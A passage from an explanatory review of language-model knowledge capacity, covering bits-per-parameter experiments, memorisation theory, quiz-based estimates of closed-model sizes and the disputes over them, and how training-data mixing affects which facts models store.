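Basareh and colleagues compared this curve with others using a lack-of-fit test, which checks whether a curve misses the average results by more than the variation between repeated runs can explain. The test rejected a straight line and a power law, but not the logarithm with an offset. The evidence against the power law comes from the three largest datasets, since the test did not reject it for datasets of up to 6,240 facts. A second experiment instead fixed the model's width and searched for the largest dataset it could memorise. Again, only the logarithm with an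 offset passed the test.

The single layer has 12d² + 15d parameters. If d grows with the logarithm of N, the parameter count grows with the square of that logarithm, much more slowly than N. The model that recalled 49,920 facts had 4,617 parameters in its layer, fewer than one for every ten facts.

### Most of the parameters are in the embedding table

The layer is only a small part of that model. Every entity has its own token and therefore its own row in the embedding table, so the table grows with the dataset.

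| Facts | Width | Parameters in the layer | Parameters in the embedding table | Bits in the facts | Bits per parameter, counting both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 4 | 252 | 132 | 442 | 1.15 |
| 180 | 5 | 375 | 315 | 1,063 | 1.54 |
| 780 | 9 | 1,107 | 2,367 | 6,257 | 1.80 |
| 12,480 | 16 | 3,312 | 66,608 | 150,000 | 2.15 |
| 49,920 | 19 | 4,617 | 316,217 | 700,000 | 2.18 |

The layer's 4,617 parameters could hold fewer than 148,000 of the largest dataset's 700,000 bits, even at 32 bits each, so the embedding table must hold at least 550,000.

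Between the last two rows of the table, the layer's parameters increase by only 39%, but the total number of parameters rises 4.6-fold. The number of bits in the facts rises 4.7-fold, almost exactly in proportion to the total.

A constant number of bits per parameter also explains why the width grows logarithmically. Each new entity brings three new facts, each with n possible answers, which makes 3 × log2 n bits. It also brings one new row of d numbers. If each number holds r bits, the row can hold the three facts when

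d = 3 × log2 n / r

With 16,640 entities, three facts contain 42 bits, and a row of 19 numbers can hold them at 2.2 bits per number. If we assume 2.15 bits per parameter for the table and layer together, we can predict the width for each of the six largest datasets to within 0.6. The two-bit rule predicts the logarithmic curve for a model that gets a new row for every entity.

Basareh and colleagues' combined count, 2.04 to 2.19 bits per parameter for the larger datasets, seems to level off. Their test rejected two curves that keep rising, a logarithm and a power law, but did not reject either of the two levelling-off curves they tried. The lower ratios for small datasets are unsurprising because most parameters in the smallest models are in the layer, which needs a minimum size to work.

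They nevertheless suggest that language models may be able to store much more knowledge than earlier estimates indicate. The combined count does not support this, because it puts capacity close to Allen-Zhu and Li's estimate, even though these models had up to 40 times as many exposures as theirs.

### When the vocabulary stays the same

An ordinary language model has a fixed vocabulary and represents most names with several tokens. Its embedding table has no separate row for each person or company, so the table doesn't grow when the model learns about more of them. The layers have to store most of the additional facts.

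Basareh and colleagues tested vocabularies of different sizes, each with 9,216 facts. With 9,216 entities and one relation, a width of 6 was enough, and the layer had 522 parameters. With 96 entities and 96 relations, the table was much smaller, so the model needed a width of 45 and about 25,000 parameters in its layer, 48 times as many.

They point out that this doesn't test how width grows with the number of facts when the table has a fixed size. Width can't grow only logarithmically in the long run, because the total number of parameters would then grow at most with the square of log N, while the information in N independent facts grows at least in proportion to N. Eventually the parameters would have too few bits to store the facts.

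Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies are a better guide to ordinary models because they use the same 3,275 tokens no matter how many people they describe. In their model with 255 million parameters, the vectors for those tokens make up only about 1% of the parameters. The model still stored about two bits per parameter, so the rule also seems to hold when nearly all the parameters are in the layers.

### Adding layers

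Basareh and colleagues also kept the width at 8 and added layers. The largest dataset a model could memorise grew about 6.6-fold, from 730 facts with one layer to 4,850 with 16. The lack-of-fit test rejected a straight line, but not a logarithm or a power law in which the number of facts grows as the number of layers to the power 0.65.

The embedding table and the length of the answer list also affect this comparison. The 16-layer model has only about 9.4 times as many parameters as the one-layer model because the table didn't grow as fast as the layers. The facts contain 8.9 times as many bits because each answer comes from a longer list of entities. The ratio is about 2.0 bits per parameter with one layer, 2.4 with two or four, and 1.9 with 16.

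The limit on training steps may partly explain the decline in the deeper models. Successful runs with one layer typically finished in about half the allowed steps, while those with more layers typically took 77% to 91% of them. A higher limit might therefore have let the deeper models memorise more.

Basareh and colleagues repeated the width experiment with the design of OLMo-3, a recent family of open models. It could recall 6,240 facts at a width of 6, whereas the GPT-2 design needed about 14. They don't give its total number of parameters, so its capacity per parameter is uncertain. It stores about 2.7 bits per parameter if it has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens, as LLaMA does, or about 5.3 if it uses one table for both. The widths are also so small that increasing one by a single unit changes the ratio considerably. This leaves open whether some designs can store well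 over two bits per parameter, but the required width again grew much more slowly than the number of facts.

### How much depends on the training settings?

When Basareh and colleagues let the search adjust only the learning rate and batch size, the models needed to be much wider. Width grew roughly as N^0.75 instead of log N, so the layer's parameter count grew as N^1.5, faster than the number of facts, N. Measured this way, bits per parameter would fall as datasets grew, even though the only difference was how well the models were trained.

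They argue that earlier studies found linear growth because of limited tuning and short training. This doesn't fit the earlier results very well, since the restricted search produced growth worse than linear, and Allen-Zhu and Li had already reached two bits per parameter with little tuning. The more important difference is which parameters each study counts. Still, the experiment shows that a poor choice of settings can change the shape of a scaling curve as well as its height.

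Training on random samples of the facts sometimes caused sudden jumps in the loss that took many steps to undo. Using every fact at each step eliminated these jumps. Training also slowed sharply as the model approached the minimum width, so stopping an experiment early will lead to an overestimate of the number of parameters needed.

### Facts that follow from other facts

Two other datasets contained regularities. In the symmetric dataset, every fact also held in reverse, as with siblings, so half of the facts followed from the other half. In the two-hop dataset, the third relation combined the first two, as "grandmother" combines "parent" and "mother", so one third of the facts followed from the rest.

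With 360 facts or more, both datasets needed narrower models than unrelated facts did. These datasets contain less information than unrelated facts, so we would expect this result if models store a fixed number of bits per parameter and training finds the regularities. Under the restricted search, all three kinds of data needed the same width, so the models apparently failed to use the regularities.

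This may bear on Lu and colleagues' finding that a model uses as much capacity to store both directions of a fact as to store two unrelated facts. Better tuning might have reduced the capacity needed. However, the two directions were harder to store together in their study, because the facts involved names of several tokens and a different question in each direction.

In the last dataset, some facts appeared much more often than others, following Zipf's law. The most common fact appeared N times in each step, the second N/2 times, and so on down to once for the rarest. The required width grew in much the same way as when all facts were equally common. But even the rarest fact could appear 40,000 times during training, so this result concerns how much a model can hold, not how well it learns facts that seldom appear.

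### A square-root law and the precision it needs

Basareh and colleagues describe their results as closer to theory, which they say allows capacity to grow much faster than linearly with the number of parameters. They are referring to Kajitsuka and Sato's *On the Optimal Memorization Capacity of Transformers* (2024), which proves that a transformer can memorise labels for N different sequences with about √N parameters, ignoring logarithmic factors, and that no transformer can do it with substantially fewer.

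This is consistent with the counting argument, which requires the number of parameters to grow in proportion to N only when each parameter has a fixed number of bits, b. In Kajitsuka and Sato's construction, b grows to about √N, so the total is still about N bits.

The construction sorts the inputs into about √N groups and gives each group a very long number whose binary digits list the group's answers. A second number lists the group's inputs in the same order. Later layers find the matching input and read off its answer.

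For a million yes-or-no facts, this means roughly 1,000 parameters of 1,000 bits each. With ordinary 16-bit parameters, storing a million bits would take at least 62,500 parameters. Kajitsuka and Sato also give a version for limited precision, which needs about N^(1−ε) parameters of about N^ε bits each, where ε is between 0 and 1/2. At ε = 0, the precision hardly grows with N, and the parameter count is again roughly proportional to the number of facts.

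Another version of the theorem includes an embedding table and adds the size of the vocabulary to the parameter count. In Basareh and colleagues' main experiment, the vocabulary is about a third of N, so this term alone grows linearly with N.

The square-root law is therefore consistent with a constant number of bits per parameter at fixed precision. It shows that counting parameters without counting their bits can be misleading. The law also establishes only that suitable parameter settings exist, without showing that training finds them. Allen-Zhu and Li's models stored about two bits in each 16-bit parameter, far fewer than this construction requires.

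### Storing facts between fixed vectors

In *Understanding Factual Recall in Transformers via Associative Memories*, Nichani, Lee and Bietti (2024) give every token a fixed random embedding, so only the other parameters can store facts.

Their simplest memory is a single matrix, W, with d² parameters:

W = Σ u_f(x) e_xᵀ

For each fact, e_x is the vector of the input x and u_f(x) is the vector of its answer. Multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the other gives a d × d matrix, and W is the sum of these matrices over all facts.

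To recall an answer, the network multiplies W by e_x and chooses the answer whose vector best matches the result. The right answer gets a score of about 1, plus interference from the other facts. Two random vectors of length 1 overlap by about 1/√d. Each other fact adds the product of two such overlaps, which is about 1/d in size and may be positive or negative, so N of them add up to about √N / d. The right answer therefore stands out as long as N is well below d², the number of parameters.

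This argument requires every input to have a different answer. Nichani and colleagues prove that the matrix can store a number of facts proportional to its number of parameters, up to logarithmic factors, even after each parameter is rounded to a small number of bits. They prove similar results for an MLP and for a one-layer transformer, which can store its facts in either the attention part or the MLP. In their experiments with random facts, the number of facts a transformer could learn grew linearly with its number of attention and MLP parameters.

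They also criticise square-root constructions as unwieldy, and note that training can't learn them at low precision. Their own single matrix is much easier to reach, because one step of ordinary gradient descent on a simple objective produces it.

### Moving facts from the layers to the table

Nichani and colleagues found linear growth outside the embedding table, while Basareh and colleagues found logarithmic growth in width. Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) explain the difference with a direct comparison in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. They trained one-layer models on facts about N subjects and R relations, with the subjects' vectors either trainable or frozen at random values.

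Ravfogel and colleagues prove that with trainable vectors, a width of about R × log N is enough. Each subject's vector can hold codes for all R of its answers side by side, and a small MLP picks out the code for the relation in the question. The table of subject vectors then has N rows of about R × log N numbers each. They note that the total number of parameters is similar to that of a model that stores the facts in its layers.

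They tested this with eight relations and between 128 and 32,768 subjects, looking for the smallest width that gave 95% accuracy:

| Subject vectors | MLP | Growth of the required width |
|---|---|---|
| Trainable | Either kind below | log N |
| Frozen | 64 hidden units | About N |
| Frozen | 4d hidden units | About √N |

In both frozen results, the number of MLP parameters grows roughly in proportion to the number of facts. The results look different because the parameter count is proportional to d for an MLP with 64 hidden units and to d² for one with 4d hidden units.

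Two further tests confirm that the trainable models keep their facts in the subject vectors. In the first, Ravfogel and colleagues froze a trained network, drew a new set of facts and calculated new subject vectors for them. The unchanged MLP answered questions about the new facts with substantial accuracy, so it had learned how to select an answer rather than the answers themselves. In the second, they examined models too narrow to hold all the facts. Between 78% and 84% of the wrong answers were correct for a different relation of the same subject. We would expect this if each subject's vector holds all of its answers and the MLP sometimes picks the wrong one.

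They also derive a bound that covers the table and the layers together. It applies to questions that chain two or more facts, such as who the mother of someone's wife is, when the model must answer without writing out the intermediate step. With the terms rearranged, it is

W + (N + R) × D ≥ (R − 1) × N × log2(N / e)

Here W is the number of bits in the attention and MLP parameters, and D is the number of bits in one token's vector. Longer vectors allow smaller layers and vice versa, but the total can't fall below the limit on the right.

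In released models, the layers may assemble the useful vector for a name that has no row of its own in the embedding table. Ravfogel and colleagues looked for facts about real people, companies and films in five models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-14B. A linear map could often recover a person's attributes from the vector at the last token of the name, and this worked better in the middle and later layers than in the embedding table.

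### Building an MLP to hold a given set of facts

Researchers who calculate an MLP's parameter values directly, without training, take the subject and answer vectors as given, so they count only the MLP's parameters. They try to reach the limit from the counting argument, which is about F × log V parameters for F facts with V possible answers.

Nichani and colleagues' guarantee for an MLP is far from this limit. Dugan and colleagues estimate that it requires about F × (log V)^12 parameters. For a million possible answers, the eleven extra factors of log V multiply the requirement by more than a trillion. In practice, the construction needs far fewer parameters than the guarantee requires, but still many more than a trained MLP.

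Dugan and colleagues reach the limit by compressing the answers. Producing a full answer vector of d numbers for each of F facts would take about F × d parameters. Their MLP instead produces a short code of about log V numbers, which a random matrix expands into a vector close enough to the right answer's vector that the right answer scores highest. They prove that the number of parameters grows at the optimal rate if the answer vectors are easy to tell apart, but they prove the same for the number of bits only in a special case with very simple vectors.

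A simpler recipe comes from Garcia, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *MLPs are Hebbians*. A Hebbian memory stores pairs by adding up their products, as Nichani and colleagues' matrix does. Garcia and colleagues first use two random matrices to turn each subject's vector into m new numbers, then store the products of these numbers and the answers. With random vectors, the right answer beats every other by a margin of at least

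1 − C × √(F log F / (m × d))

where C is a constant. The MLP has about 3 × m × d parameters, so the margin stays positive if the number of facts is at most about P / log P, where P is the number of parameters. When there are as many possible answers as facts, each fact contains about log2 F bits, and the total number of bits again grows in proportion to P.

The margin matters because attention passes the MLP a noisy subject vector, so an MLP that scores the right answer only slightly above the others may fail inside a transformer. Garcia and colleagues prove that a transformer block can still store facts at the optimal rate if the noise from attention is limited. With a version of the recipe that adapts to the data, the block needed 15 to 63 times fewer parameters than with Nichani and colleagues' construction.

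None of these results contradicts a constant number of bits per parameter, and the newest ones show how an MLP could achieve it. But they don't explain why trained models store about two bits per parameter, because they show only how the number of parameters needed grows with the amount of knowledge stored, not the constant factor. That factor is large for the constructed MLPs, which needed about 20 times as many parameters as normally trained ones in Dugan and colleagues' experiments. Training the two parts of the construction, instead of calculating them, reduced this to about four times as many.

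## Do released models show the same limits?

Unlike the invented biographies, the web pages, books and code used to train a released model contain an unknown number of bits of knowledge. Nobody knows how often each fact appears in them either, and most developers don't publish their data. Researchers therefore rely on indirect evidence, asking the models factual questions and looking at how the scores vary with model size and how obscure the facts are.

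*Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal et al., 2023) found that accuracy on a question depends strongly on how many training documents mention the entity it concerns. Within BLOOM, a family of open models, accuracy on rare facts rose almost linearly with the logarithm of model size. Several studies from 2026 extend this work to many more models.

### Questions that sort models by size

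Li released *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* in April 2026 and revised it substantially in July. Its 1,400 questions fall into seven tiers of 200, from common knowledge to facts that hardly any model can recall. GPT-5 wrote most of the easy questions but could not reliably write hard ones, because it can only write questions about facts it can recall. Li took the hard ones mainly from Wikidata and databases of computer science researchers.

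Six "landmark" models determine each question's tier. For example, a question goes into the third tier if the third landmark answers it correctly and the second does not. Li dropped the questions that a smaller landmark got right and a larger one got wrong (about 15% of the candidates), because this usually means the question is ambiguous.

| Tier | Landmark model | Parameters | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
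| 1 | Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 0.5 billion | Capital of Norway |
| 2 | Qwen 2.5 7B | 7.6 billion | Composer of the Enigma Variations |
| 3 | Qwen 3 32B | 32 billion | Founding year of Hunan Normal University |
| 4 | Qwen 3 235B | 235 billion | Research field of the computer scientist Peter Druschel |
| 5 | Kimi K2.5 | 1 trillion | Founding year of Eliot, Maine |
| 6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Undisclosed | Research field of the computer scientist Jeffrey Helt |
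| 7 | None answers correctly | – | Country where Tadekho Hill is located |

Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, grades the answers. A correct answer scores one point, and a wrong answer or a refusal scores zero. For a question about a researcher, an answer must name both the field and something specific, such as a paper or an institution, to score the full point. Naming only the field scores half a point. A model's overall score is the average of its seven tier scores.

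### From a score to a parameter count

Li fitted a line to the scores of 93 open models from 19 developers, with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters:

A = 0.242 + 0.159 × log10 N

A is the score, between 0 and 1, and N is the number of parameters in billions. A model with ten times the parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher, and one with twice the parameters about 5 points higher. The line accounts for 91% of the variation in the scores (R² = 0.910).

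To test the method, Li left out each model in turn, refitted the line and used the omitted model's score to estimate its size. The estimate was typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5. It was within a factor of two for 72% of the models and within a factor of three for 86%. The worst estimate was for Nvidia's Nemotron-70B, at about 490 billion parameters instead of 70 billion. These results may slightly overstate the method's accuracy, because Li had already excluded models that refused unusually often or seemed to have lost knowledge in later training.

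The slope of the line depends largely on how the questions were chosen, so it is weak evidence of how much a parameter stores. If each landmark model could answer every question up to its own tier and none beyond it, the score would rise from one seventh at 0.5 billion parameters to five sevenths at 1 trillion. That is about 17 points for each tenfold increase, close to the 16 that Li found. Models from other developers also fall near the same line, which is more informative because it means that roughly the same facts are hard for all of them.

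For mixtures of experts, Li found that the total number of parameters accounted for 67% of the variation in scores, while the number used for each token accounted for 41%. This fits Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that idle experts also store facts. However, the difference may be smaller than it looks, because most of these models use similar numbers of parameters per token, roughly 10 to 40 billion, which makes any relation with the score harder to see, as Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) point out in *Sanity-checking incompressible knowledge probes*. In the April version, the typical error in estimating size was a factor of 1.69 with the parameters used per token and 1.49 with the total.

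Li also tested whether newer models know more than older ones of the same size. Newer models do much better on reasoning benchmarks, and a proposed "densing law" holds that capability per parameter doubles about every three and a half months. But scores on Li's questions rose by only 0.13 points a month for models of a given size, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Sturb and LawrenceC confirmed this with several other versions of the analysis.

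The result clearly rules out the densing law for obscure facts, since the law would imply a gain of about 1.3 points a month. But it doesn't show that knowledge per parameter has stayed constant. The upper end of Li's confidence interval is 0.33 points a month, or 4 points a year, which is the gain we would expect from making a model about 1.8 times as large. We would also expect little or no gain if developers kept training on similar data, even if their models still had room for more facts.

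### Estimates for closed models

Many developers don't disclose their models' sizes, so Li estimates them from the models' scores by solving the formula for N, the number of parameters in billions. GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, so log10 N is (0.826 − 0.242) / 0.159, or about 3.67, which gives roughly 4.7 trillion parameters.

| Model | Score | Estimated parameters | 90% prediction interval |
|---|---|---|---|
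| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5 to 15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1 to 11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9 to 9.6 trillion |
| GPT-4.1 | 77.2% | 2.2 trillion | 0.7 to 6.9 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07 to 0.75 trillion |

Even these wide intervals probably understate the uncertainty for the models at the top of the table, because the line was fitted to very few open models with a trillion parameters or more. The method also assumes that closed models are much like open ones in how they were trained and how they decline to answer. Since a 5-point increase in accuracy doubles the estimated size, a modest departure from that assumption can change the estimate greatly.

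Refusals can make a model look smaller than it is. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points lower than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would imply that it is about 22 times smaller. But it refused 85% of the fifth-tier questions, while the older model refused 15%. Li attributes most of the gap to this difference and treats the estimates for models that often refuse as lower bounds. The same applies to Claude Opus 4.8, whose estimate is less than a fifth of that for Claude Opus 4.6.

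Reasoning before answering can also raise a model's score without changing its parameters. DeepSeek V4 Pro gained 17.3 points this way, enough to multiply its estimated size by 12. The average gain across 30 models was only 2.3 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro's result shows that a score can greatly understate what a model has stored.

Training data also affects the scores of models of the same size. Filtering out pages about small towns and minor museums will lower a model's score. Training on more computer science papers will raise it, because 43% of the questions in the three hardest tiers are about computer scientists.

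Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the output of another, could lower or raise the estimate. The larger model's output may rarely mention obscure facts, so the smaller model may never learn them. But the smaller model may also learn well-chosen facts more efficiently from that output than from web text. Distillation may be common even among models not sold as distilled. Li found that Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 often gave the same wrong answers as several other companies' models, which would be unlikely if it had trained on entirely separate data.

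### The dispute over scoring

The April version of *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* estimated that GPT-5.5 has about 9.7 trillion parameters, and this estimate attracted wide attention. Sturb and LawrenceC reproduced the analysis and found two serious problems with it.

The first was in the scoring, which in that version deducted a point for each wrong answer, so a model that guessed a lot could get a negative score on the hard tiers. Li wrote that these negative scores were kept, but the code replaced them with zero. This mainly raised the scores of small models, which guess more, and made the line flatter. On a flatter line, a high score corresponds to a much larger model.

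The second problem was that at least 131 questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. For example, some asked about a researcher who shared a name with another.

Correcting both problems reduced the estimate for GPT-5.5 to about 1.5 trillion parameters, with an interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. The corrected line also fitted the open models less well. Sturb and LawrenceC take the size of the change as evidence that the estimates are unreliable, and they don't claim that 1.5 trillion is right.

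In a public response, Li wrote that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days, and conceded that the method "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". The July revision removes 89 faulty questions and no longer penalises wrong answers, so there are no negative scores to handle. But the estimates are still sensitive to the scoring rule. With the July data, the other rules Li tried put GPT-5.5 anywhere from just under 1 trillion to 4.9 trillion parameters.

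### A formula for size and frequency

Li's line depends only on a model's size. In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) also consider how common the topic is. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from "energy" to "school dropout prevention in rural areas". They measured how common each topic is by counting the works in OpenAlex, a catalogue of research, that mention it in their title or abstract. The counts range from 8.6 million down to 32.

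An automatic service, SourceVerify, checked whether each reference existed and whether its title, authors, year and other details were right. A second model judged whether the reference was relevant. Multiplying the two scores gives a quality score between 0 and 1. One of the researchers co-founded SourceVerify, so the other four handled the comparison with human reviewers. The service's results matched the reviewers' 94% of the time, and it never accepted an invented reference as real.

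The main formula uses 16 models from the Llama, Gemma, Qwen and Mistral families, with 1 to 405 billion parameters and no mixtures of experts:

Q = σ(1.48 × log10 P + 0.46 × log10 S − 5.19)

Q is the quality, P is the number of parameters in billions and S is the number of works on the topic. The function σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)) is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1, so quality rises slowly at first, then faster, and levels off near 1. For a topic with 10,000 works, the formula gives a quality of 0.12 for a model with 8 billion parameters and 0.37 for one with 80 billion. A model needs about twice as many parameters to reach the same quality on a topic with a tenth as many works.

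The formula accounts for 60% of the variation across models and topics. Size alone accounts for 42%, and frequency adds 18%. Much of the rest comes from differences between models of the same size. For instance, Llama 3.1 8B had a quality of 0.32, while Qwen3 8B had 0.05.

Smith and colleagues don't report how well the formula predicts models left out of the fit, but their results for mixture-of-experts models allow a rough check. The predictions below use each model's total parameter count and are averaged over the 24 topics.

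| Model | Total parameters | Predicted quality | Measured quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 1,600 billion | 0.82 | 0.85 |
| Kimi K2 | 1,000 billion | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 671 billion | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Qwen3.5 | 397 billion | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 230 billion | 0.59 | 0.31 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 120 billion | 0.50 | 0.14 |

Three of the predictions are very close, but the other three are much too high. The formula may do better on ordinary models, the kind it was fitted to. Still, it seems to describe the general trend better than it predicts any one model.

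The frequency term also needs careful interpretation because, as Smith and colleagues acknowledge, their count mixes the number of facts about a topic with how often each fact appears. A model asked for ten works on education can give the ones it recalls best from a huge literature. Rural dropout prevention has few relevant works, so the task would be harder even if each one appeared in the training data as often as the works on education.

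Comparing the papers that each model recalled correctly avoids part of this problem. The median paper recalled by Llama 3.1 8B had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for Llama 3.1 405B. Larger models recall papers with fewer citations, as we would expect if they can store facts that appear less often in the training data.

Progress on the rarest topics could be slow. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on rural dropout prevention. Smith and colleagues estimate that reaching 0.90 on the second topic would take about 50 trillion parameters, although their published, rounded coefficients give about 33 trillion. Both figures are at least about 80 times the size of the largest model used to fit the formula, so they illustrate the trend but are a poor guide to planning.

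### Counting the fact instead of the topic

Some facts about famous subjects are obscure. Thousands of pages may mention a well-known bridge, for example, but few of them include the year it opened. Li compared how often models could name an institution, landmark or place with how often they could give the year it was founded. For obscure entities, with Wikipedia pages in no more than five languages, the rates were similar, at 30% and 26%. For prominent ones, with pages in at least 16 languages, models got the name right 73% of the time but the year only 47%.

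The kind of fact also matters. Given the prominence of each subject, models recalled the founding years of academic journals better than expected and those of towns much worse than expected. Li suggests models did worse on towns because a town's founding date often appears only in the history section of its Wikipedia page, while other pages mention the town for unrelated reasons. This is plausible, but Li could not count the mentions without access to the training data.

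In *Beyond Scaling*, a paper presented at the ACL conference, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) searched the training data of 21 public models whose developers had disclosed it, and of three models of their own. Their predictor, Size-dependent Mutual Information, combines how often a piece of knowledge appears in the data, how specific it is, and the size of the model. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another, so it can distinguish a name that nearly always appears with the answer from one that appears with many different things.

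The predictor can be calculated before training begins. For models with more than a billion parameters, it accounted for over 70% of the variation in accuracy on questions answered without reference material, and it did significantly better than counting repetitions. This extends Kandpal and colleagues' finding by suggesting that the content of the relevant documents matters as well as their number.

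Jiang and colleagues also report diminishing returns from more data and larger models, and evidence of an upper limit on how much knowledge a model can retain from pretraining alone. They measure that limit by accuracy on questions, so it can't be compared directly with two bits per parameter.

### Why the scores can't be turned into bits

Li presents the method as an application of the capacity results, because a model that knows many facts must have enough parameters to store them. This requirement hardly constrains the estimates. If each of the 1,311 questions in the cleaned set were worth about 9 bits, like a founding year, the set would contain about 12,000 bits, which would fit in 6,000 parameters at two bits each. A model with a trillion parameters would have room for 2 trillion bits. The size estimates therefore come from the comparison with open models, which doesn't use the two-bit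 figure.

The questions can't measure a model's total knowledge either, because they aren't a random sample of the facts it might have learned. Li chose questions to separate models of different sizes, and Smith and colleagues tested only scholarly references.

As in earlier quizzes, marking answers right or wrong also gives full credit for lucky guesses and none for partial knowledge, such as when a model narrows a founding year to two possibilities but picks the wrong one.

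A model may also store a whole fact but fail to produce it. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that the leading models encode nearly all the facts they were tested on but struggle to recall many of them. If this is right, much of the difference in scores between recent models may come from how well they recall facts, and post-training could improve scores without increasing how much the models store.

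The figure for invented people doesn't necessarily apply to released models. Released models see each fact fewer times and must also learn other material, which probably lowers the amount of factual knowledge they store per parameter. But real facts are related to one another, so each takes fewer bits to store. Nobody has measured the net effect.

The upward trends in the scores don't help settle whether released models have the same limits. If every released model stored half a bit of factual knowledge per parameter instead of two, larger models would still know more than smaller ones, and common facts would still be easier to recall than rare ones. Li's line could also be the same, because it relates scores to parameter counts without measuring how much each parameter stores.

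## Which facts does a model leave out when it cannot store them all?

A model that cannot store every fact in its training data should store common facts first, because training lowers the average loss and a common fact contributes more to that average than a rare one. Experiments broadly confirm this order, but trained models also fail to store some facts that they seem to have room for.

### What one bit of capacity is worth

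Suppose a random fact contains b bits, and p is the share of the model's predictions that concern it. A model that has not stored the fact has a loss of b bits each time it comes up, and a model that has stored it has no loss. Storing the fact therefore lowers the expected loss by p × b bits and uses b bits of capacity. Its marginal value, the reduction in loss from one more bit of capacity, is

(p × b) / b = p

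The number of bits saved per bit stored doesn't depend on a fact's length, so a 16-bit birth date saves as much per bit as a 1-bit gender if both come up equally often. An ideal learner, meaning one that makes the best possible use of its capacity, stores the most frequent fact first and continues in order of frequency until it is full. It can also store part of a fact. Narrowing a birth city from 200 possibilities to 100 takes one bit and saves one bit each time the city comes up.

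For example, a model with room for 400 bits can store only 40 of 100 facts that are 10 bits each. If the facts' frequencies follow Zipf's law, the frequency of the fact at rank i is proportional to 1/i. The sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/100 is about 5.19, so the most common fact accounts for 1/5.19, or about 19%, of all occurrences, and the hundredth for about 0.2%.

The ideal learner stores the 40 most frequent facts, which account for 4.28/5.19, or about 82%, of occurrences. This lowers the average loss from 10 bits per occurrence to about 1.75. If it instead stored four bits of every fact, the loss would fall only to 6 bits. Storing the other 60 facts would take another 600 bits and cover only the remaining 18% of occurrences.

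The cutoff is sharp even though the frequencies change gradually. The fortieth fact comes up only 2.5% more often than the forty-first, but the ideal learner stores the fortieth in full and leaves out the forty-first entirely.

### Why shared rules come before single facts

A rule that helps with many facts can be far more useful per bit than any one of them. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, a person's employer determines the city where they work. With 100,000 people and 263 employers, each employer has about 380 people. If each biography appears with frequency p, a bit that stores a person's birth city is useful with frequency p, while a bit that stores an employer's city is useful with frequency of about 380p, because it helps with all 380 biographies.

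More generally, suppose a rule takes b bits to store and saves s bits on each of k facts, all with frequency p. Its value per bit is

k × s × p / b

A rule can be worth storing even if every fact it helps predict is too rare to be worth storing separately. Grammar and common phrases help predict a large share of all sentences, so an ideal learner would store most of them before any rare fact.

### A sudden jump in recall

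Ordinary training text contains many such patterns, and dense factual sources make up only a small part of it. Less than 0.1% of the tokens in the OLMo 2 models' training data come from Wikipedia. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) mixed invented biographies with web text to find out how much a model learns from a small source.

Each biography gave five attributes, and its wording and sentence order changed every time it appeared. The mixing ratio, r, was the share of training tokens that came from the biographies. The models had 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters and used the architecture of Pythia, a family of open research models. A fact counted as memorised only if the model completed a sentence with the exact value.

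Small models trained on 32 billion tokens, including biographies of 320,000 people, recalled almost nothing from the biographies. Above a critical model size, recall rose quickly to more than 60%. The critical size was smaller when biographies made up more of the training text.

Recall also jumped as the ratio rose at a fixed model size. A 70-million-parameter model recalled almost nothing at ratios up to 0.25 and began to improve steadily only above 0.3. For a 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, recall stayed near zero up to a ratio of 0.3 and reached 80% at 0.4. Gu and colleagues found similar jumps at 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. The loss on the biographies also changed abruptly, so requiring exact answers does not fully explain the jumps.

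They also found jumps in a simple reasoning task. In a collection of mathematical web pages, they replaced every page containing the word "slope" with worked examples of calculating the slope between two points. Models learned the calculation only above a critical size or mixing ratio.

To test whether the models needed more training, Gu and colleagues extended the 70-million-parameter model's training to 512 billion tokens at a ratio of 0.2. This training included each biography about 3000 times, but the model still recalled almost none of them. Models trained only on biographies reached two bits per parameter after 1000 exposures.

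At ratios above 0.4, the training needed to reach a given accuracy was roughly inversely proportional to the ratio, as it would be if only the number of exposures mattered. At lower ratios, the required training grew much faster. At 0.25, reaching 40% accuracy took more than twice as many steps as an exponential curve fitted to the higher ratios predicted.

### A knapsack with two kinds of text

The biographies alone would fit in the 70-million-parameter model. If their attributes have as many possible values as Allen-Zhu and Li's, the facts about 320,000 people amount to about 15 million bits, and the model could hold about 140 million at two bits per parameter.

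Gu and colleagues suggest that web text is a better use of a model's limited capacity than biographies. They compare the model to someone filling a knapsack, who first takes the items with the most value per unit of weight and may take part of an item. Likewise, the model divides its capacity between biographies and web text to minimize total loss.

Let p now be the frequency of each fact within the biographies. In the whole mixture its frequency is r × p, so this is also its marginal value. The marginal value of web text depends on how much of it the model has already learned. Larger models usually have a lower loss on web text, with diminishing returns, and Gu and colleagues describe this with a power law:

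L(m) = C + A × m^(−α)

L is the loss on web text, m is the capacity spent on it, and C, A and α are constants. One more bit lowers this loss by A × α × m^(−α−1). Web text makes up a share 1 − r of the mixture, so the biographies become worth learning when

r × p > (1 − r) × A × α × m^(−α−1)

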